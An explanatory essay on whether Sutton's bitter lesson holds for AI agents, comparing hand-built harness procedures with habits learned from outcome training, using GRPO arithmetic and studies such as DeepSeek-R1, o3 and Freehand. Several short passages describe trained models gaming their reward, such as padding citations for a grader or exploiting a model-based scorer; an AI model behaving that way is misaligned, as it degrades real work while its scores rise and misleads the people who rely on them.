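# The bitter lesson in agent design: hand-built procedures versus learning from outcomes

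## What does the bitter lesson claim, and what counts as hand-built procedure in an agent?

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general AI methods that use more and more computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that have researchers' knowledge of a subject built in. His examples were game-playing programs, speech recognisers and image classifiers. Software engineers have since applied the argument to AI agents, which did not exist in their present form when he wrote.

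An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model acts through tools such as a web search or a command line, gets the result and acts again. Most agents also contain some hand-built procedure, which is a way of working that people chose and built in before the agent gets the task. For example, the agent might have to plan before it searches, or check every source before it writes. If Sutton's lesson holds for agents, such procedures are a stopgap, and models that learn purely from the outcomes of their work will overtake agents that follow them. Whether it holds depends on what Sutton claimed and on which parts of an agent count as procedure, which is a broad category.

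### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases the lesson on four observations about the history of AI. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run, however, the improvement levels off and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because most of the field wanted the approach based on built-in knowledge to win.

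The exponentially falling cost of computation drives this pattern. Sutton treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one instance of that broader trend. He says most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is nearly the only way to make progress. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

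Search and learning are the two families of methods that seem able to use unlimited amounts of computation. Search means trying out many courses of action and comparing where they lead. Learning means adjusting the numbers inside a system using data or experience. On a machine ten times as fast, a search program can examine roughly ten times as many chess positions, but a hand-written rule about where to put a rook gets no better. With more computation, a learning system can work through more examples with a larger network.

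Sutton's essay also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and for agents this argument may matter more than the economic one. He thinks simple theories of space, objects or other agents will always leave most of that complexity out. He concludes that designers should build in only general methods for finding good approximations to it, and that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". A written procedure for doing research or fixing software is the kind of simple theory he has in mind.

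His evidence comes from four fields. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search on special hardware. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been pursuing methods that drew on human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched at scale and learned by playing against themselves. The programs learned a value function, which estimates how good a given position is.

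Speech recognition took longer to move away from hand-built knowledge. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that treat speech as the observable output of a sequence of hidden states. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades they came to dominate language processing as a whole, most recently through deep learning. The language-processing researcher Anna Rogers (2026) quotes an old joke in the field that the recogniser got better every time somebody fired a linguist. Computer vision changed in the same way. Early systems looked for edges, simple solids from which to assemble an object, or features that researchers had designed by hand.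 Modern networks use none of these methods and, on Sutton's account, keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image, and a few invariances.

Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps at first, and that building it in need not conflict with relying on computation. In practice the two do conflict, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become attached to what they have invested in, and the added knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer take full advantage of computation.

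Sutton leaves open how long the changeover takes. In one place, the extra computation arrives a little after a research project ends. In another, Go lags chess by two decades, and in speech the change spreads "gradually over decades". That is a wide range for somebody deciding what to put into an agent this year, and the essay gives no way to narrow it.

### Two replies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to "The Bitter Lesson" within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolution, for example, which saves a network the large amount of computation needed to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, collect and label the training data, and increasingly design special chips to suit the architecture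 and training. Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Drivers don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red, but the network could not reliably identify colour under changing light. People could collect and label enough images to teach it, but in his view that would build in human knowledge just as programming a colour stage by hand would. He called it "sleight of hand" to describe such systems as free of human knowledge, and argued that an honest comparison would count the total cost of a solution, including the people and the electricity.

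Brooks returned to the dispute in 2025 with *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He concedes that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical in both speech and vision, and that it meant throwing out the explicit models of phonemes, edges and shapes. But he points out that hand-built preprocessing still comes before the learning. Speech systems cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Language models receive text already cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000 for English.

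The best answer to Brooks is to accept nearly all of this and ask what sort of knowledge has survived. Convolution builds in the assumption that a cat may appear anywhere in an image, but the network still has to learn what a cat looks like. As a commenter on Brooks's original post put it, the trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Sutton's essay lists convolution among the things modern networks use, so he can hardly have meant that designers contribute nothing. Peike Li, on a personal blog, describes human knowledge as moving upstream while machines take over the layers below. On this reading, the lesson is about which human contributions last, which is a weaker claim than "computation wins" but easier to defend and more useful to someone building an agent.

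Rogers observes in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, so the lesson does not rule out knowledge that other people put into its training text. Sutton has called it an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson.

Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider, disputes the bitter lesson's account of chess history. At its peak, Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert study of games its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook behind its own pawn about half the credit for an open file if the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this rule critically important in the second game against Kasparov. So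 the standard example of brute force was a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that later taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if somebody had tried its approach on the computers of 1997. He also complains that the lesson's word "ultimately" is uninformative, because it might mean five years or a hundred, and in the meantime a hybrid may be the right thing to build.

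*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a 2025 essay, presents the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton, because it overtook Leela, a large self-taught network, by placing a far smaller network inside a conventional search program. But the human part of that hybrid has been shrinking. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the engine in 2020 could judge a position using either a function that experts had handcrafted from chess concepts or a network that had learned from millions of evaluated positions. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted function in 2024. People still help design the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 gave it extra information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 dropped some of that information as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns. Nielsen was right that the hybrid was the thing to build in 1997 and for a good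 while afterwards, but the handcrafted evaluation eventually gave way to a learned one, as Sutton expected.

Nielsen's other examples hold up better. No one makes operating systems or pocket calculators out of neural networks, and Nielsen notes that human insight into algorithms has contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster chips have. He thinks that dismissing these as non-AI problems only avoids the difficulty by definition. A more interesting reply is that an operating system consists of explicit rules no matter who wrote it. Coding agents now write a great deal of such software using skill they gained from training, so the fact that a program is explicit and readable is little evidence that a person worked it out.

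### The agent loop, and where people put procedure in it

Suppose an agent has to write a research report, with sources, on the safety of a new type of battery. The agent consists of a model and a harness, which is all the software around the model: the instructions, the tools, the handling of memory and the code that calls the model in a loop. Some writers call the harness a scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent, and a research agent works the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to search for battery fires. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This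 repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

The model has no memory between calls, so everything it can use about the job so far must be in the prompt. The prompt keeps growing, but each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. When the prompt nears a set threshold, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the earlier history with something shorter so that work can continue. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first step to last.

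A designer can put procedure in four places in the harness. The most obvious is the instructions. "Find two independent sources for every figure" is a method somebody chose. The design of a tool can also impose a method. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an early coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths (directions to a file from wherever the agent happens to be) once it had moved out of the main folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped because the model, though unchanged, could no longer use relative ones.

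Control flow is the strictest of the four. Ordinary program code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. Anthropic calls such systems "workflows" and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. The workflows it lists include chains, in which each call works on the previous call's output, and loops, in which one call drafts and another criticises. Skill files, which explain how to do a certain kind of task, are much looser. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), only a short description of each file is in the context window from the start, and the model opens the full text if the task seems to need it.

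*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes a scale that runs from an open instruction, through a broad prompt, a list of skills and an executable skill card, to a fully scripted pipeline. A test at the open end shows whether the agent can discover a method, while one nearer the scripted end shows only whether it can carry out and adapt someone else's method. A minimal harness sits near the open end, with few tools, short instructions and no prescribed workflow.

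The other places for procedure are in training, and a user of the finished agent never sees them. Developers can pay skilled people for demonstrations, worked examples of how to do a task, and train the model to imitate them. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes, sees in this a large-scale return of the expert systems era, when companies paid specialists to turn their thinking into rules. Now the specialists write out their reasoning and the model absorbs it. (Engineers sometimes speak of distilling human process, by which they mean finding out how skilled people do a job and writing that into an agent's design. Model distillation is a different thing, the training of one model on the outputs of another model or system.)

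Developers can also use process rewards, which score the individual steps of a rollout. If developers reward the battery agent for writing an outline before its first search, it will learn to write outlines. An outcome reward scores only the final result.

Even then, somebody has to choose the training tasks and the verifier, which is the test, program or judge that decides whether a result is good. These choices are a borderline case of hand-built procedure. A verifier that checks whether each source supports the claim attached to it defines what the agent should achieve, much as the rules of chess define checkmate, and nobody counts those rules as hand-built procedure in AlphaZero. But developers often write verifiers as rubrics, which split the reward into separate weighted dimensions, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. A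 rubric line that gives points for a section on limitations already prescribes the form of the report. If developers add a few more lines like that, they are prescribing method again, through the reward.

### Who produces the procedure, and where is it stored?

Arguments about agents and the bitter lesson often conflate who produces a procedure with where it is stored. Either people or a learning process can produce it, and it can be stored in either the harness or the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. All four combinations exist.

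| | Stored in the harness | Stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **People produce it** | Handwritten instructions, workflows and skill files | Habits copied from expert demonstrations or instilled by process rewards |
| **Learning produces it** | Harness code that a program writes and keeps if test results improve | Habits that emerge when training rewards only results |

Learned procedure in a harness is the least familiar of these. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) keeps the model and its tools fixed and learns only the harness code. It starts from a bare scaffold with no complete strategy and uses a separate set of tasks to decide which new versions to accept. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) used a learning program to write fixed workflows, which mostly did better than the ones engineers had written. These workflows are as rigid as any others when they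 run, but no engineer chose their steps.

Distinguishing where a procedure is stored from how it was produced resolves an apparent contradiction in the recent literature. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes developers looking for capability first in the weights, then in the prompt, and now in the harness, with its memory stores and skill files. Anthropic describes decisions moving the other way, from the harness to the model, and advises developers to keep asking what they can remove. Both accounts are mainly about where procedure is stored, while Sutton's claim is about how it is produced. A change in the harness's size is therefore not, by itself, evidence for or against him. The contents of a growing harness may have been learned, and a harness may shrink only because developers used expert demonstrations to train the procedure into the weights.

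Three versions of the report-writing agent illustrate these cases. The first is a fixed workflow, like the web research system that the engineer Lance Martin released in late 2024 (Martin, 2025). One call to the model turned the user's request into a list of sections. Workers then researched and wrote all the sections in parallel, and the program joined them together. Martin avoided tool calling because models were still unreliable at it. They became reliable within months, but his design could not use the improvement. It also split every question into sections, even when that didn't suit the question, and the reports could be disjointed because no worker saw what the others were writing.

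Martin then let the system plan its own research with several agents, but kept the rule that each agent wrote its own section, and the reports stayed disjointed. Only when he moved all the writing to a single final step did he get rid of the assumption he had started with. The result scored 43.5 on a public benchmark for research reports, which put it in the top ten. His is one developer's account, and the models were improving while he redesigned, so it cannot show how much each change was worth. It does show how a procedure can outlive its reason, and how a developer can miss that even while looking for it. (Martin went on to write Anthropic's advice about stripping harnesses down, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

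The second version is a minimal harness. The agent gets a search tool, a way to open pages, a text editor and a few lines of instruction that state the question and require a source for every claim. The model decides whether to outline first, how many pages to read and when to stop. This version still draws on human procedure, because the model was trained on a vast number of reports and guides to writing them, and perhaps also on demonstrations by professional researchers.

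In the third version, the developers keep the minimal harness and use outcome training to improve the model's reports. They run the model on thousands of questions, grade the finished reports, and adjust its weights to make what it did in the better runs more likely. Nobody tells the model how to do research, but people still pick the questions and build the grader. If the grader counts citations without checking the sources, the model will learn to add more citations. The second and third versions may use identical software, including the instructions, and differ only in the model's weights. An experiment that compares two harnesses around the same model can therefore distinguish the first version from the second, but it can't measure the effect of the training in the third.

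## How can training on results alone teach an agent a procedure?

The third version of the battery agent learns through outcome training, a form of reinforcement learning. Models trained this way often develop habits that developers never rewarded directly, such as planning a search or checking a figure twice. The mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

Suppose the developers have a question with a checkable answer, such as the temperature at which a particular electrolyte ignites. They have the agent attempt it eight times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so these runs, called rollouts, differ. In one, the agent opens the manufacturer's data sheet, and in another it relies on a forum post. A verifier compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training program then adjusts the model's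 weights to make the actions in the higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in the lower-scoring rollouts less likely.

"Better" here means better than the rest of the group. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), measures this with a number that researchers call the advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, defines it as

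Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, n is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

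For each rollout, the program calculates a small change to the weights that would make that rollout more likely. It multiplies each change by the rollout's advantage and adds up the results. Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of any word and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

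Rare successes count for more. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets only −0.38. But if all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the all-failure case affects exactly the problems from which the model has most to learn. A model that solves a task in 1% of its attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time.

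### How habits spread without a reward of their own

Suppose an agent checks a second source in one rollout out of five. It gets the right answer 50% of the time when it checks and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so overall it succeeds 26% of the time. On average, rollouts that include a check therefore score 0.24 above the overall mean, and the others score 0.06 below it. Checking becomes more likely over repeated updates, even though the verifier doesn't test for it. Each update also reinforces whatever else the agent did in a successful rollout, such as opening an irrelevant page. But irrelevant steps turn up about as often in failures, so their effects roughly cancel over thousands of rollouts. Planning and backtracking can spread in the same way as checking, and so can a trick that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer.

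Training uses only rollouts that the model produced, so it cannot reinforce checking sources if the agent never checks one. The starting model must therefore already plan, check and backtrack some of the time, which it can do because it learned from text written by people who do these things.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this dependence in a small, controlled setting. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) was given arithmetic problems in an invented notation. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. Before the outcome training, the researchers taught one copy of the model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third a random mixture of the two. All three solved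 about 80% of short problems. After outcome training on longer ones, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. The mixed copy reached at least 95%, because it had learned which method to use on each type of problem. It learned this rule from outcomes, since the training rewarded only correct answers, but it had been taught both methods beforehand, and no new method appeared in any run.

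A useful habit that emerges from training can be hard to reproduce with a written rule. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with 4 billion parameters before and after outcome training on mathematics. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, usually before re-examining a step, while the original wrote it about 0.3 times. When the researchers forced the original model to write "Wait" at points picked by a fixed rule, its accuracy on 120 competition problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Other simple rules for inserting such words did no better than leaving the model alone, and most did much worse. The trained model had learned when to pause, which the rules did not capture. Zhang and colleagues tested only a few fixed rules, so a cleverer one might work, but their result is a small example of Sutton's point that simple written theories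 leave out most of what matters.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used outcome training on a large scale to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason. The model was rewarded for correct answers, with simple rules checking the mathematics and test cases checking the programs. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

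On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%. The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and rose sharply after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum length of a response at step 8,200, which may explain part of the rise.

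The headline figures may overstate how much of this the model learned from outcomes alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, the company also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have learned from such models' output. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for a version trained conventionally. So exposure to other reasoning models isn't necessary, though the gain was far smaller than in the headline figures. The starting model's capacity also matters. In early experiments, DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME from two other models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

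R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made a different model, R1, its main product. It first trained the model to imitate thousands of examples written in a more conversational style. This made the model much better at following instructions but cut its AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised the score to 79.8%. For writing and other tasks without a reliable verifier, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and only a short period of reinforcement learning.

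### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether outcome training adds abilities to a model or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still outperform the untrained one when both get hundreds of attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that outcome training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, while it loses some of the rarer ones. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark,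 a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. It had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Copying a stronger model, by contrast, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek's results also favour copying for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after its own outcome training and 72.6% after imitating R1's output.

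Experiments in 2026 confirmed the pattern and narrowed down its cause. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model's lead over the base model disappeared at 256 attempts, where the two solved 61.4% and 61.6% of the problems. They then let the base model write nearly everything and used the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. The combination recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. At 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. These results suggest that training improved a small number of decisions that affected everything after them, but also made the model's responses too alike.

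Cai and colleagues found that ordinary outcome training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models. They then ran three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it briefly on worked solutions from a teacher model, and went back to outcome training. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to result from groups in which every attempt fails, and a few well-chosen demonstrations can get a model past it.

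These studies mostly tested single answers to mathematics problems. The results look different for agents, which act over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each one. It found that outcome training extended what agents could do on tasks that required them to combine several uses of a tool, mainly because they reasoned better about what they had retrieved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) also found that training extended what agents could do, but attributed this more to recovering from errors and persisting through long tasks than to better individual actions. The advantage could shrink or reverse when the agent was allowed few interactions.

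The difference makes sense because reliability compounds. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time will complete all 20 about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore look like a new ability. Pass@256 is also not much use to somebody who wants one report on batteries and can't tell which of 256 drafts is right. Yue and colleagues say they use the measure to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge its practical value. So even if outcome training mostly selects and sharpens methods the model already uses, it can still teach an agent a working procedure, but it can't easily supply a method that the starting model never uses.

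Training on results alone can also teach an agent to combine methods, if the training tasks require it. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and others on whole sequences of operations, rewarding both only for correct final answers. Models trained on sequences also did well on single operations, but models trained on single operations improved little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. He, Li and colleagues also trained a model to imitate step-by-step solutions generated from a template. It did well on problems of the size it had practised but much worse on larger ones, where outcome training worked better. A developer who trains each stage of a job separately may therefore get an agent that can do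 every stage but can't combine them to complete the job.

### A hand-written strategy against o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the most direct published comparison between a written procedure and a learned one. It compares o1-ioi with the later model o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. It trained the reasoning model o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming problems, then added a strategy that its engineers had designed.

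The strategy divided each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part. It ran these on test inputs the model had helped create and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted up to 50 programs in turn, starting with the hardest part. The engineers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.

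With o3, OpenAI dropped nearly all of this. It gave the model each problem in full, had it generate 1,024 solutions, and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. CodeForces, in the table below, is a website that runs programming contests and rates competitors.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score (50 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 (random choice of submissions) |
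| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 without the strategy | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The hand-built strategy added 407 points to the CodeForces rating, whereas the extra training on programming had added only 134 to o1's. But o3 easily beat the whole system, and it had learned part of the strategy without OpenAI's engineers specifying it. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

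However, OpenAI changed the model and the strategy together, and o3 had far more training than the older model. (The IOI result also came from a later version of o3 than the CodeForces result, with more recent training data.) The experiment shows that a better-trained model beat an older one that used a written procedure, but OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with the o1-ioi strategy, so we can't tell whether the procedure would still have helped.

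Engineers are still adding strategies to trained models two years after o1-ioi competed. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method similar to o1-ioi's, which generates many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in turn. The method took gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to gold-medal level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a hand-designed method for repeatedly refining solutions, and uses that method with both of its models on the IOI 2025 and 2026 problems.

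### Research agents trained end to end

Programming contests have short tasks and exact scores. Research on the web is closer to the battery agent's work, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes in detail how Alibaba trained an agent for it. The researchers chose a plain agent loop with five tools because of Sutton's essay, which they cite, and they argue that frameworks with elaborate prompts or rigid structures risk becoming obsolete as models improve.

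In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two successes in eight would get +0.75 each and the failures −0.25. The team removes questions that the model always or never solves, which give no signal, and keeps replacing mastered questions with harder ones. It also leaves out some failed rollouts, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because training on all of them could make the model collapse. The researchers conclude that good data and a stable training environment matter more than the choice of algorithm.

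The agent learns only part of its procedure from outcomes. The researchers followed the bitter lesson for control flow, but relied on their own ideas about research for memory and training data. Before reinforcement learning, they train the agent on large amounts of synthetic material in which models plan, reason and choose between actions, and then train it to imitate successful rollouts by other models. They also built an alternative mode for long tasks, in which the agent keeps rewriting a summary report and continues from that instead of from its full history. They defend this design by comparing it with the way people do research, which is the sort of justification Sutton warns about.

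The finished model scored 32.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, against 26.6 for OpenAI's deep-research agent. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, it scored 43.4 against OpenAI's 51.5. These results come from the whole pipeline, including imitation. Although the agent can write reports, its training reward depended on whether it had found the right answer. A battery report has no single right answer, so training an agent to write one would need a different verifier.

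Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, show more clearly what outcome training can do without such preparation. They had language models generate 3,255 tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, with an automatic test for each. They then trained agents in a minimal harness using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. On new tasks from the same generator, a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 10.7% to 53.3%. On TerminalBench 2.0, a harder set of tasks written by people, it improved only from 2.2% to 3.4%.

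The best of the three models was first trained on 15,000 examples copied from a stronger model, and scored 6.7% on TerminalBench after outcome training. In 39% of the tasks it never solved, it got stuck repeating the same commands. Agents that succeeded tended to try something different after an error, but outcome training had not made this habit reliable on unfamiliar work. The training taught these small models a procedure, but mostly for the kind of task they had practised.

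### When does learning overtake a written procedure?

The argument for leaving procedure to training depends on how far further training can raise a model's score. Suppose developers give one copy of a model a written procedure in a minimal harness, and train another copy further and run it without the procedure. As they use more computation for training, the second copy will eventually outscore the first, unless its score levels off before then. On CodeForces, o1-ioi scored 1807 without its written procedure and gained 407 points with it, so a further-trained model had to pass 2214 without the procedure, and o3 did.

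The argument assumes that learning doesn't stall too early. OpenAI found that o1's performance rose consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, but it is hard to predict from a rising curve where it will flatten. Learning can stall for ordinary reasons. The Tongyi researchers found that training runs with shorter context windows reached a lower maximum reward, because some of the questions needed more room. Training can also run out of questions that the model solves sometimes but not always. This is a shortage of data more than of computation, and it is worse on long tasks because each pass-or-fail reward contains so little information.

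The verifier also has to measure what people want. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that when a model does the scoring instead of fixed rules, the model being trained increasingly learns to exploit the scorer as training continues. The measured score S(C) could then rise above b + g while the actual work got worse. The training tasks have to resemble the real ones, too. The agents in *Endless Terminals* would have looked ready to replace a written procedure if tested on tasks like those they trained on, but far from ready if tested on TerminalBench.

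The weakest assumption is that g applies only to the older model. Part of the o1-ioi strategy was brute search, which is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and its benefits can grow with computation. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362.14 without any selection strategy. More importantly, developers can also add a procedure to the newly trained model. The relevant comparison is between S(C) and S(C) + g(C), where g(C) is the gain that the procedure still gives to a model with that much training. The written procedure stops being useful only if g(C) falls to zero or below. That might happen if the model has learned to do the same thing better, or if the procedure stops it from using a better method. Measuring g(C) requires running the same strong model in harnesses with more and less procedure.

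## Do strong models do better with less hand-built structure?

Several teams compared minimal and elaborate harnesses in 2026. With the strongest models, the minimal ones usually did about as well or somewhat better, and they often cost less. Weaker models more often needed the extra structure. These results roughly fit Sutton's argument, but most of the tasks had answers that a program could check, and the teams that reported the clearest wins had built the winning harness themselves.

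### Freehand

In December, *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a minimal harness from Microsoft Research. It gives the model a shell (a command line for running programs and handling files), control over its own memory and a usage meter, and leaves every other decision to the model. The instructions are about 200 words long and prescribe no workflow. The model sets its own time limit for each command. After every turn, the meter shows how much of the context window the model has filled, how much money it has spent and how long it has been working.

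The most unusual part of Freehand is its memory. The history is a file that the model can edit through the shell. If the battery agent opened a long safety standard to find one temperature, it could keep the temperature and delete the rest straight away. Codex, by contrast, starts compaction once the context window is 90% full, according to *FreeHand Agent Harness* (alokrm, 2026).

The vendors' own harnesses specify far more in advance than Freehand does. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports that Codex starts each session with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools, and Freehand with about 350 tokens and one tool.

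Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in Freehand and in each developer's own harness, on five benchmarks that included command-line work, scientific computing and the use of desktop programs. Freehand scored higher in all 11 model-benchmark pairings, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49% less. The widest gap was on OSWorld 2.1, the desktop benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94. In a side-by-side rerun, the other harnesses took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand.

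With lower-tier models, the vendors' harnesses scored higher instead, by 5 to 7 points according to alokrm, who worked from the project's documentation and press coverage. So g(C), the gain from a written procedure, was negative for the frontier models and positive for the weaker ones.

The comparison with the vendors' harnesses doesn't show which change mattered, because Freehand drops the long instructions, most of the tools, the fixed time limits and the automatic summaries all at once. Freehand also outscored a harness that had only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so having fewer tools can't be the whole explanation. Some of the gain may come from the meter, which adds information and doesn't remove any procedure.

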